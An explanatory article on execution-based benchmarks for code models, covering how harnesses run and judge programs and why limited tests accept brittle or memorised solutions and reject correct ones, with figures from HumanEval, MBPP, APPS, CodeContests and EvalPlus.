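# Execution-based benchmarks for code models: how output-matching tests can reward memorised or brittle solutions

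## What an execution-based benchmark is

An execution-based benchmark is a set of programming tasks that measures a code model (a language model that writes programs) by running the programs it writes. The benchmark's designers choose test cases in advance, each consisting of an input and either its expected output or a rule for judging the output. Software called the harness runs the model's program on each input and checks the result. A program passes if it gets every test case right. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs sampled for a task passes. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls pass@k the de facto standard.

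The method is automatic and needs few resources, but the harness checks only outputs, and only for the inputs on its list. A program can therefore pass even if it fails on other inputs, or if the model memorised it from its training data.

### Why researchers stopped comparing text

Before execution became the norm, researchers mostly graded generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution, a program assumed to be correct. Some required an exact match, while others used BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts have in common.

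A program can be written correctly in many ways, so comparing its text with a reference solution can reject correct code. In *SPoC* (2019), Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues noted that `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` do the same thing when `b` is a Boolean, but an exact match rejects one of them. They graded with test cases instead, on 677 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) reported that 60.9% of its model's translations from C++ to Java passed the unit tests but only 3.1% matched the reference text, so exact matching would have rejected about 95% of the translations that passed.

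Text comparison also rewards wrong programs that look right. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, illustrate this with a function that checks whether a word is a palindrome. Changing one `!=` to `==` leaves the text 99% similar by their measure but makes the answer wrong on every input they tried. Rewriting the function as a single line that compares the word with its reverse lowers the similarity to 48% but changes no answers. They then gave four text-based metrics 100 pairs of equivalent programs and 100 pairs in which one program was a slightly altered, wrong copy of the other. All four metrics scored the wrong copies higher than the equivalent programs. CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, gave the equivalent pairs 0.49 on average and the wrong copies 0.97.

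One might hope that such errors wash out over a whole benchmark, so that the better model still gets the better average. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found a case where they did not. On interview-level and competition-level problems, BLEU ranked a small GPT-2 model above GPT-Neo, which solved nearly three times as many problems overall. Their BLEU scores also went up as the problems got harder and the models solved fewer of them. More recently Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, had a model translate 1,024 compiled C programs back into a higher-level form and checked by execution which translations still behaved like the original. The correlation between text similarity and correct behaviour ran from −0.13 to 0.35, depending on the metric and the compiler settings. (The C programs were random machine-made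 ones, so the exact figures may not carry over to code that people write.)

Execution-based benchmarks run a program on a sample of inputs because the ideal grader, which would decide whether two programs behave alike on all inputs, cannot exist for programs in general. Näumann and colleagues note that this question is undecidable, a result that goes back to Henry Rice in 1953. Formal proof can settle particular cases, but Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, judged a general verifier for arbitrary benchmark problems to be infeasible. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, add the more practical argument that human developers already judge code by running it, since most teams accept new code only once it passes their tests.

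Researchers still use text metrics, which avoid the expense of writing and running tests. Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers since 2021 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluations.

### HumanEval, MBPP and APPS

Three benchmarks that came out between May and August 2021 set the pattern for execution-based testing of language models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average tests per task | Origin of the tasks | What the model writes |
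|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | 21.2 in the test half | Contest and practice websites | A function or a whole program |
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 | Written by hand for the benchmark | A function |
| MBPP | 974 | 3 | Written by crowdworkers | A function |

APPS came first. Hendrycks and colleagues collected its problems from sites such as Codeforces, Kattis and Codewars, sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels, and split them evenly between training and testing. Problems have 21.2 tests on average, but some in the test half have only two. The best model in the original paper, GPT-Neo, solved about 1% of the test problems.

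Chen and colleagues at OpenAI built HumanEval to measure Codex, a model they had trained on public code from GitHub. Each task gives the model the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a plain-language description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. One docstring describes a function that returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list, and includes the example that 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with a single attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none.

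*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a benchmark from Google Research. Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote the short problems, each with a solution and three tests. Half of the solutions are five lines or shorter. The standard prompt includes all three of the tests used to score the model's code. Kulal and colleagues, by contrast, had kept some of their tests hidden from the system until the final check.

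The last column of the table reflects two ways of connecting a program to its tests. In the function interface, the harness calls the model's function with chosen arguments and checks the value it returns. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) breaks such a test into the input values, the expected result, and an assertion, which is a line of code that stops with an error if the returned value differs from the expected one. Anything the function prints normally doesn't affect whether it passes. In the whole-program interface, which contest sites use, the program reads its input as text and prints its answer, and the harness compares the printed text with the stored text. APPS contains both kinds of task, and its prompts specify which one applies.

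### One task and three programs

In a toy example, the task is to read a whole number n, at least 1, and print the sum of the even numbers up to and including n. The harness checks the output for only three inputs: 2 should give 2, 5 should give 6, and 10 should give 30. In the function interface, the second test would be the line `assert even_sum(5) == 6`. In the whole-program interface, the harness feeds in the text "5" and checks the output for the text "6".

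Here are three programs that a model might submit. The formula program is correct:

```python
n = int(input())
k = n // 2
print(k * (k + 1))
```

The operator `//` divides and drops the remainder, so k is the number of even numbers up to n, and 2 + 4 + … + 2k equals k(k + 1). The lookup program holds the three expected answers and nothing else:

```python
n = int(input())
print({2: 2, 5: 6, 10: 30}[n])
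```

The rounding program has the right idea and a bug:

```python
n = int(input())
k = round(n / 2)
print(k * (k + 1))
```

Python's `round` function rounds a number exactly halfway between two whole numbers to the even one. For n = 5, it rounds 2.5 to 2, which happens to be right. For n = 7, it rounds 3.5 to 4, and the program prints 20 instead of the correct answer, 12.

| Program | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 7 (not tested) |
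|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2 | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| Lookup | 2 | 6 | 30 | crashes |
| Rounding | 2 | 6 | 30 | 20 |

The harness passes all three programs. The rounding program is wrong at 3, 7, 11 and every fourth number after that, so it is right about three-quarters of the time, and the lookup program is right on only three inputs.

Models have written wrong programs similar to both of these. One MBPP task asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63. Only one of its three tests uses a Woodall number, 383, and Austin and colleagues found that their model had submitted a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else. They found such cases to be rare. Liu and colleagues describe an error similar to the one in the rounding program. ChatGPT had to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but its program sorted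 them and then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that does not keep order. On HumanEval's test inputs the elements came out in the right order anyway, so the program passed until Liu and colleagues added more tests.

### Wrong verdicts and remembered answers

A false acceptance, usually called a false positive in papers, is a wrong program that passes every test. The lookup program and the rounding program are both examples. They are also brittle solutions, meaning they are right on the tested inputs and wrong on other valid ones.

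A false rejection, or false negative, is a correct program that fails a test. Suppose the person who wrote the third toy test had added up the answer by hand, forgotten the 10, and stored 20. The formula program would print 30 and fail. Real benchmarks contain mistakes like this; Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. Vague wording can have the same effect, because a model may solve a sensible reading of the task that differs from the one used to write the tests. If the toy task had said only "up to n", a program that left n out would have followed a reasonable reading and still failed.

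Austin and colleagues ran into this with MBPP, where one task asked for "the number of squares in a rectangle" without further detail. They corrected part of the set by hand, and on the 100 tasks they could compare before and after, the share their largest model solved rose from 63% to 79%. Clearer instructions also help a model write a better program, so not all of that gain comes from correct programs that had been wrongly rejected. But some edits fixed only the tests, including two cases where the old tests compared decimal numbers for exact equality, which a correct program can fail because of a tiny rounding difference.

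Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks, solutions or close copies in a model's training data. If the toy task and the formula program had been on a public web page in the training set, the model might reproduce the program from memory. The program would rightly pass, because it is correct. It would be a mistake, however, to take the pass as a sign that the model could also handle a task it has not seen, such as adding up the multiples of three, and better tests would not prevent that mistake.

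Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand so that their model would not have seen the solutions in training. The model had trained on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, and they knew of more than ten repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems, some of which are in the APPS benchmark. But they also published HumanEval on GitHub, so later models could have trained on it.

A behaviour-preserving edit changes a program's text but leaves its output the same for every input. Examples are renaming `k` to `half` in the formula program and rewriting the product as `(k + 1) * k`. The harness should return the same verdict before and after such an edit, whereas a text-matching score would drop. Replacing `n // 2` with `round(n / 2)` does change the output for some inputs, but the three tests would not detect it.

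### What a finite list of tests can establish

Adding n = 7 to the toy benchmark would expose both wrong programs, but someone could then add a fourth entry to the lookup program and pass again. A lookup program can pass a test list of any length this way and still be wrong elsewhere, as long as the task allows more inputs than the list contains. Passing every test therefore doesn't show that a program is correct on untested inputs, although a failed test does prove that the program did not produce the stored answer.

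In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the classic statement of this limit, writing that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, the same test would now take about seven months, but two 64-bit numbers have 2^128 combinations, which no machine will be able to test in full.

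The saying has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct relative to the specification. If the toy task limited n to the numbers from 1 to 100, a hundred accurate tests, one for each input, would rule out false acceptances. A lookup program with a hundred entries that passed them would then be a correct solution, even if its author knew nothing about adding even numbers.

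Dijkstra's argument applies to a mechanism tested as a black box, and his remedy was to reason about the program's structure. Anyone who read the three-entry lookup program would spot the problem at once, but an execution-based harness compares outputs without examining the code.

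## How a program is run and its output compared

A model responds to a benchmark task with text, usually some code plus an explanation. The harness finds the program in that text, runs it on each test input, collects what it prints and compares that output with the stored answer. A mistake at any of these steps can change the verdict even when every test is accurate.

A program must pass every test, so a correct program fails if even one test in fifty wrongly rejects its output. A single test that is too lenient often does no harm, because the other tests can still catch a wrong program. A fault in the comparison rule is more serious than a fault in one test, because the same rule usually applies to all of a task's tests.

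### Finding the program and starting it

The evaluation script in AReaL, a public code repository from inclusionAI, returns the last code block in a reply after skipping very short blocks and, under a strict setting, any that are not valid Python. Suppose a model answers the toy task (print the sum of the even numbers up to n) with the formula program in one block and a usage example in a later one. The script could return the usage example, and the model would then fail the task without its correct program being run. Under the strict setting, a model may also get credit for a program it had replaced, because the script returns an earlier draft if the final program has a syntax error and the draft does not.

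The harness also has to identify the program's language. The contest site Kattis uses the file extension, but Python 2 and Python 3 share one, so Kattis' *Problem Package Format* tells them apart by a marker line in the file. The version can change the output. Under Python 3, the toy example's rounding program wrongly prints 20 for n = 7. Python 2 drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so the same program prints 12.0, the right number in a different format.

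Some harnesses rewrite the program before running it. One of them is CCFlows' *testing_utils_codeforces.py*, a public harness for Codeforces problems. An opening comment describes it as based heavily on Hugging Face's version of the APPS metric, though its rules may differ from those of APPS itself. It moves every line that starts with `import` or `from` to the top, puts the rest inside a function and calls that function once per test. Most programs behave as before, but the treatment breaks some correct ones:

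- If an import statement runs over several lines, only its first line moves, and the program no longer compiles.
- If a program keeps a running total in a global variable and updates it from inside a function, it crashes, because the variable is no longer global.
- Contest programmers often read large inputs through `sys.stdin.buffer`, which is faster. The harness swaps the normal input for a text object that has no `buffer`, so these programs crash too.

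All three faults cause the benchmark to reject correct programs because of their coding style.

A model's program may also loop forever, use up the machine's memory or delete files, so harnesses usually run it in a separate process with restricted powers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, describe a large version of this arrangement. They rebuilt the tests of CodeContests, a dataset of more than 13,000 contest problems, and needed over 300 million program runs to evaluate the result. A judging container sends the program and a single input to an execution container, which runs the program and sends back the output. The judging container then does the comparison, so the program never runs in the same place as the code that judges it. (A later section covers programs that interfere with their harness.)

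### Time and memory limits

Contest programs must be fast as well as correct. A program that solves the toy task by adding the even numbers one at a time would be right for n = 10 but would not finish in any reasonable time for n = 10<sup>18</sup>. Slow programs like this pass if the time limit is too generous or the inputs are too small. If the limit is too tight, the harness rejects programs that are fast enough for the contest.

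Harnesses also differ in what the time limit covers. OpenJarvis' *livecodebench*, a third-party scorer for the LiveCodeBench benchmark, gives each test its own limit, while CCFlows by default allows 10 seconds for all of a task's tests together. Under the shared limit, a program that needs half a second per test would pass with 10 tests and time out with 25, so adding easy tests could turn a pass into a failure. After a timeout, CCFlows marks every test as failed, even those the program had already passed. It also records any other uncaught error from the test run as a timeout, so a "timeout" in its log may be a fault in the harness.

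A memory limit that is too low crashes correct programs, while a harness with no memory limit, such as CCFlows, can pass a program that the contest would have stopped for using too much memory.

### Comparing the output

The simplest rule requires the output to match the expected text character by character. Looser rules compare the text word by word and ignore spacing, accept numbers that are close enough, or ignore the order of the words. The table applies four such rules to small examples.

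| Task | Stored answer | Program prints | Correct? | Exact text | Word by word | Numbers within 10<sup>−6</sup> | Words in any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum the even numbers up to 10 | 30 | 30 and a space | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Average 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 2.50 | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Sort 4, 1, 2 | 1 2 4 | 4 1 2 | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| List the divisors of 4 in any order | 1 2 4 | 4 1 2 | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

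Every comparison rule gives the wrong verdict on at least one row. The sorting task and the divisor task have the same stored answer and the same output but need opposite verdicts. No single rule can be right for both, so the harness has to choose the rule according to the task.

Wang and colleagues therefore provide eight ready-made rules. The strictest compares the full text, including every space and line break. Others compare words, whole numbers, very large whole numbers, or yes/no answers regardless of capitals. The remaining three compare decimals, with a tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup>, 10<sup>−6</sup> or 10<sup>−9</sup> on the absolute or relative error. If a is the stored answer and x is the program's answer, the absolute error is |x − a| and the relative error is |x − a| / |a|. Relative error matters for large answers because a computer stores only a limited number of digits, so an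 answer in the millions has fewer left after the decimal point.

CCFlows uses one rule for everything. It converts both texts to lower case, treats any run of spaces and line breaks as a single space, and splits the texts into words. By default the two texts must have the same number of words, and each pair of words must match as text, as whole numbers, or as decimals less than 0.01 apart. This handles the trailing space and the 2.50 correctly, but it also lets through several kinds of wrong answer:

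- If the right probability is 0.001 and the program prints 0.004, it passes with an answer four times too large.
- If the task asks for the binary code 0011 and the program prints 11, it passes, because the two are equal as whole numbers.
- If the task asks for a grid of two rows and three columns, a program can print the same numbers as three rows of two and pass.
- If two whole numbers differ, the harness goes on to compare them as decimals, and above 2<sup>53</sup> (about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup>) Python's decimals cannot represent every whole number. The toy task's answer for n = 200,000,000 is 10,000,000,100,000,000, and a program that printed one more than that would pass.

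The same rule can also be too strict, because the 0.01 limit applies to absolute error. If the stored answer is 1,000,000.123 and the program prints 1,000,000.2, the program fails, although the relative error is less than one part in ten million and many contest tasks would accept the answer.

CCFlows also has an option, off by default, for tests whose truncated text ends in an ellipsis. With the option on, the harness ignores the last line of the program's output and doesn't count certain crashes as failures. If no output remains, the program passes the test, even if it printed nothing to begin with.

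Harness authors often start from each other's code. LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, uses a modified version of the APPS checker. Its maintainers fixed cases that the original did not handle and simplified the rest to suit their own problems. Two harnesses derived from the same code can therefore give different verdicts on the same output.

With the function interface, tests usually compare outputs using Python's `==` operator. Python treats the list `[1, 2]` and the tuple `(1, 2)`, another kind of sequence, as unequal. If the task didn't specify which to return, a correct function can fail for returning the other one. But Python treats `True` and `1` as equal, so a function that returns `True` passes a test that expects a count of 1. Decimals also cause problems, as they did in MBPP, because `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false in Python.

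### Tasks with several right answers

Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces have more than one right answer. In Codeforces problem 25B, for example, a program must split a phone number into groups of two or three digits, separated by hyphens. The number 1234567 has three right answers: 12-34-567, 12-345-67 and 123-45-67. A harness that stores one of them and compares text will reject a correct program that prints either of the others.

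The harness could store all three, but many tasks have far too many right answers to store. In topological sorting, for example, a program must order items to obey rules of the form "A comes before B". With n items and no rules, all n! orders are right, and for 20 items that is about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

Contests solve this with a checker, a small program that judges an output by rule. It receives the test input, the program's output and the reference answer. For the phone number, it would confirm that the output contains only digits and hyphens, that every group has two or three digits, and that the joined digits match the original number. These checks don't require the reference answer, but a checker may need it when a task asks for the best solution. In a shortest-route task, for example, the checker can use the map to test whether a route is possible and the reference answer to test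 whether it is short enough.

Writing a checker for every task in a large dataset is a lot of work. Wang and colleagues compared seven earlier datasets, including APPS, HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, and found that none had custom checkers. They used a language model to build checkers for CodeContests+. The model determines from the problem statement whether several answers are possible, often from a sentence stating that any valid answer is accepted. If there is only one right answer, the model picks one of the ready-made rules. Otherwise it writes a checker, which the system tests on the sample output from the problem statement. If the checker rejects the sample, the system returns the error to the model, which revises the checker.

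Because the sample output is always right, this trial can expose a checker that is too strict but not one that is too permissive. Wang and colleagues found that most of the model's mistakes were in being too strict, which makes the trial more useful than it might seem.

Wang and colleagues ran the tests from the original CodeContests, which lacks checkers, on human submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The two main causes were the missing checkers and test inputs that broke the problem's rules, so missing checkers explain only part of that figure.

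A checker is not enough for tasks in which the program must exchange messages as it runs, such as guessing a hidden number by asking questions. These tasks need an interactor, a program that answers the questions and gives a verdict at the end. Wang and colleagues left interactive problems out. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write three candidate interactors and make slightly broken copies of the reference solution. Among the interactors that accept the reference solution, it chooses the one that rejects the most broken copies.

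### Attacking the checkers

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs that make it accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as an attacker to look for these bugs. The name comes from the "hacks" in Codeforces contests, in which contestants look for inputs that break each other's programs.

The model reads the problem and the checker's code, then attacks the checker in two ways. In a deception attack, it writes a wrong output that looks right, to test whether the checker accepts it. In a rejection attack, it writes a right output that differs from the reference answer, to test whether the checker rejects it. The model's instructions include an example of each. In the first, the checker ignores whether an array is sorted, and in the second, it rejects a valid answer in reverse order. When an attack succeeds, the model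 rewrites the checker using the case the checker got wrong, then attacks again. The process stops after a set number of failed attacks in a row.

In the phone number case study, the CodeContests+ checker deleted all spaces from the output before checking it, so it accepted 12 - 34 - 567. It also ignored an empty group at the end when it split the text at hyphens, so it would accept 12-34-567- despite the extra final hyphen. The repaired checker rejects any character other than a digit or a hyphen and treats an empty group as having the wrong length.

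The attacker can also mistake a wrong output for a right one, in which case the "repair" will damage a good checker. Shi and colleagues therefore limited the attacks on strictness to very small inputs, made the model work out the answer step by step, and had a second model review the result. Human experts stepped in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly difficult problems where checking an answer is itself a hard computation. The team also reviewed all the modified checkers by hand.

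Shi and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 CodeContests+ problems that need a checker, using C++ submissions whose correct verdicts they knew. They added their changes one at a time, starting with validators, which are programs that confirm a test input obeys the problem's rules.

| Judging set-up | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ | 4.66% | 17.82% |
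| With repaired validators | 4.50% | 17.92% |
| With repaired checkers as well | 3.38% | 15.96% |
| With new tests aimed at faulty programs as well | 3.62% | 3.95% |

Repairing the checkers removed about a quarter of the remaining false rejections and a ninth of the false acceptances. Adding new tests then caught far more wrong programs, so most of those that had been accepted had passed because of weak tests rather than lenient checkers. The checker repairs reduced false rejections more than any other change, while the new tests increased them slightly.

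Zhou and colleagues include a similar trial from the start. For each checker, their language model writes 40 test cases, each containing a plausible output that may be wrong, the correct output and the expected verdict. It then writes three candidate checkers, and the one that gets the most cases right goes into the final package. Unlike the sample-output trial in CodeContests+, this can expose a permissive checker. But the same model writes both the cases and the candidates, so a misreading of the problem may lead to the same mistake in both.

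### When the same program gets different verdicts

The same program can pass on one run and fail on the next, and timing is the most obvious reason. A program that needs 1.9 seconds passes under a two-second limit, but on a machine 10% slower it needs 2.09 seconds and fails. This can also happen on a single machine if the harness runs many programs at once and they compete for the processor. Wang and colleagues avoided this by reserving two processor cores for each execution container and running only one program in it at a time.

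In LiveCodeBench's instructions, the maintainers warn that time limits can move pass@1 and pass@5 by up to about 0.3 percentage points, and advise users who see larger swings to run fewer programs at once or raise the limit. The benchmark had about 400 problems at the time, so 0.3 points is roughly one problem. That is small enough to ignore when one model leads another by ten points, but it could reverse the order of two nearly tied models. The estimate covers only time limits, and it depends on the user's machine being reasonably close to what the maintainers had in mind. Scores can also differ because of the test set. The maintainers removed many tests to make evaluation faster and made the smaller set the default, so two published scores may be based on different tests.

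Randomness inside the program can also change the verdict. Some good algorithms make random choices and have a small chance of failing each time. If that chance is 1% per test and the tests are independent, the program has a 22% chance of failing at least one of 25 tests and a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100. A program can also be random by accident. The order of the words in a Python set can change each time Python starts, so a program that prints the set may match the stored answer on one run and not on the next. If the task accepts any order, the failure is a false rejection and a checker would fix it. If the task requires sorted output, the program is wrong and passes only by chance.

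Compilers and language versions cause differences that stay the same from run to run but vary between laboratories. To avoid spurious timeouts and crashes, Shi and colleagues copied the official Codeforces settings for C++, including its Windows compilers and 256 megabytes of stack, the memory that holds a program's unfinished function calls. A program that calls itself many thousands of times may fit within the Codeforces stack but crash on a system with a smaller one. The C++ number type `long` has 32 bits on Windows and usually 64 on Linux, so a program that fails on Codeforces because its numbers grow too large for `long` may pass on a researcher's Linux machine.

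Two evaluations of CodeContests+ suggest that the effect of the whole set-up could be much larger than LiveCodeBench's 0.3 points. Zhou and colleagues found that its tests rejected 31.6% of correct submissions, while Shi and colleagues put the figure at 4.0% for problems with a standard comparison and 3.4% for those with a checker. The repaired checkers explain little of this gap, because Shi and colleagues measured only 4.7% with the original ones. Sampling error doesn't explain it either, because Zhou and colleagues used almost 196,000 submissions and give a margin of 0.3 points. However, the two teams used different problems, and Shi and colleagues kept only C++ programs and compiled them as Codeforces does. Some of the gap may therefore come from the submissions, and some from languages, compilers and time limits.

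## Where the tests come from and how many wrong programs pass

Benchmark builders usually get a test's input and its expected output from different sources. Gaps in the inputs allow wrong programs to pass, while a wrong expected output or an input that the task forbids mostly causes correct programs to fail.

### Finding the inputs

People wrote the tests for HumanEval and MBPP by hand, which is slow, so most tasks have only a few. Contest sites have larger sets but often publish only part of them. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) points out that Codeforces truncates the tests it displays if they are longer than about 400 characters. A dataset copied from the site therefore lacks the longest inputs, which are often the ones needed to expose a slow program.

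One way to fill gaps in a test suite is mutation, which makes small random changes to existing inputs. The toy task (print the sum of the even numbers up to n) had tests for 2, 5 and 10. Changing the input 2 to 3 gives a new test, for which the right answer is 2. The lookup program crashes on that input and the rounding program prints 6, so both fail the new test.

However, mutation can produce inputs that the task doesn't allow. The toy task requires n to be at least 1, but repeated subtraction could produce −3. For that input, the formula program prints 2, while a program that adds the even numbers in a loop prints 0. Both programs are correct solutions, so a test that stored either output would wrongly reject one of them.

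A language model can read a problem's input rules and write test inputs directly. TACO, a dataset of about 26,000 contest problems, used this method. Wang and colleagues note that the model may still break the rules and that it cannot write out an input as large as a graph with a million points. A generator program avoids the size limit because a few lines of code can print an input of any length.

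### Finding the expected outputs

Benchmark builders usually run a reference solution on each input and store its output as the expected answer. If the reference solution has a bug, those answers are wrong too, so the harness rejects correct programs and accepts programs with the same bug.

Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 of HumanEval's reference solutions and compared the old and new versions. They found defects in 18 of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was meant to recognise valid dates and contained this check for the months with 30 days:

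```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the function returns `False` for the 31st of any month, including 31 December. None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the mistake. If someone had used the old reference solution to generate expected answers for more dates, correct programs would have started to fail. A correct reference solution therefore matters more as a benchmark builder generates more tests automatically.

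A common safeguard is to run several correct solutions and keep an answer only if they agree. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, measured how many solutions this takes. They used eight accepted human solutions per problem to find bugs in other accepted programs, then repeated the scoring with fewer. A single solution reproduced 92.5% of their 589 confirmed findings, and three reproduced all of them. On one problem, however, even all eight solutions gave answers that most other accepted programs contradicted, and the team withdrew 123 findings.

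Where no human solutions exist, the voters may be programs written by models. *UniCode* (2025) takes a separate vote on each test, so disagreement over one input does not rule out the whole problem. However, models can make the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues compared the votes of model-written programs with answers from human solutions on 1,795 inputs. In 15 cases the models' most common answer differed from the human answer, and the human answer was right every time.

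Requiring agreement can also discard good tests. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, found that slow but correct programs timed out on large, valid inputs, which removed some of the most demanding tests. They therefore chose their eight voting programs from the fastest correct ones.

### AlphaCode's false positive rate

Li and colleagues built CodeContests in 2022 to train and evaluate AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes contest programs. They made new test inputs from the existing ones by flipping bits, raising or lowering whole numbers, and swapping or changing characters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 printed the same output. They stopped after 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem.

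The parts of the dataset reserved for evaluation also exclude problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all have the same answer. Without the second rule, a program that always printed "YES" could pass some problems.

The count of wrong programs that still passed comes from a sample of 50 problems. A model with one billion parameters wrote many programs for each problem in the full set. The 50 problems were picked at random from those with at least one passing program, and one passing program for each was checked by hand.

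| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests before the changes | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The fourth column gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which Li and colleagues call the false positive rate. Many later papers use the same name for the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which can be a very different number. Suppose a model writes 10 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, and the tests accept all the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The tests accepted 10% of the wrong programs, but 47% of the accepted programs (9 of 19) are wrong.

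AlphaCode's rate therefore depends on the model as well as the tests. A small model that makes a million attempts at a hard problem will produce many wrong programs, and one of them may pass by luck. On APPS, the share of a stronger model's passes that are wrong could differ from 60%.

The samples were also small. Two wrong programs out of 50 is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. The same uncertainty puts the starting figure of 62% between roughly 47% and 75%. The improvement is still far too large to be chance, though the study doesn't separate the effect of the new tests from the effect of dropping weak problems.

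Slow programs remained common in the final dataset, where 21 of the 50 accepted programs gave right answers but were too slow for the contest. Small changes to short inputs rarely produce long ones, which may be why mutation did so little to stop slow programs from being accepted.

Agreement among 30 solutions was a weak check on whether an input was valid. Wang and colleagues tested all 1.18 million generated inputs against the problems' rules and found that only 67.1% were valid. Thirty programs can give the same output for an invalid input, especially if they use the same method, and a correct program that handles the input differently will then fail the test.

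### Eighty times as many tests for HumanEval

In 2023 Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution, some existing test inputs and a request for difficult new ones. Three versions of this prompt produced about 30 starting inputs per task.
2. A mutation program picks an input from the pool and changes it according to its type. A whole number goes up or down by one, a list may lose or repeat an item, and a piece of text may lose or repeat a part. For a list of lists, the program can change the inner lists too.
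3. The system discards inputs that break the task's rules. Liu and colleagues wrote these rules by hand for 83 of the tasks, as assertions such as `assert n > 0`. Valid inputs join the pool and can mutate again, with a target of 1,000 new inputs per task and a limit of one hour.
4. The harness runs the model's program and the corrected reference solution on every input and compares the results.

The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. (Four tasks with more than 100 random checks each pull up the first figure, which would otherwise be 7.3.)

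The new tests caught the ChatGPT program that sorted the common elements of two lists and then lost the order by applying `list(set(...))`. Standard Python stores a small set in eight slots, places each whole number by its remainder after division by 8, and reads the slots in order. In the original inputs that Liu and colleagues show, the only common elements were some or all of 2, 3 and 4, which come out sorted anyway. One new test used 6, 8, 1 as both lists. Because 8 has remainder 0, it comes first, so the program returned 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

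With one program per task, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed HumanEval failed the larger test set. About 14% of its accepted programs were therefore wrong, compared with 30% by the same measure for Li and colleagues' much weaker model. The 14% is a minimum, since more tests could expose more errors.

The order of the models changed as well. On HumanEval, ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama both scored 73.2%, ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama led with 67.1%, followed by WizardCoder-CodeLlama with 64.6% and ChatGPT with 63.4%. The last two differ by only two tasks, so the evidence for that reordering is weak.

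### Generators and validators

Newer systems focus more on whether test inputs follow the problem's rules. In CodeContests+, a language model lists those rules and identifies mistakes contestants might make. It then writes a generator program and about 20 commands that run it with different sizes and special cases. Rerunning a command with a new random seed produces another test.

A second program, the validator, checks each input against the rules. If an input breaks a rule, the validator reports which one, and the model revises the generator. A language model also writes the validator, and Wang and colleagues test it on the sample inputs from the problem statement. As with their checkers, this test can catch a validator that is too strict but not one that omits a rule.

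CodeContests+ assessed its finished tests by their true positive rate, the share of correct programs they accept, and their true negative rate, the share of wrong programs they reject. Using the same human submissions as in its test of the original CodeContests, it counted the problems on which both rates reached a given threshold. The largest version of CodeContests+, with 98 tests per problem on average, had almost twice as many qualifying problems as CodeContests, which has 101 tests per problem. The smallest version, with 25 tests per problem, had over 80% more than CodeContests.

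AutoCode, the system from Zhou and colleagues, chooses its validator the same way it chooses its checker, by trying three candidates on 40 cases. For the validator, 10 cases are valid inputs and 30 are inputs that narrowly break a rule, so the trial can expose a candidate that fails to check a rule.

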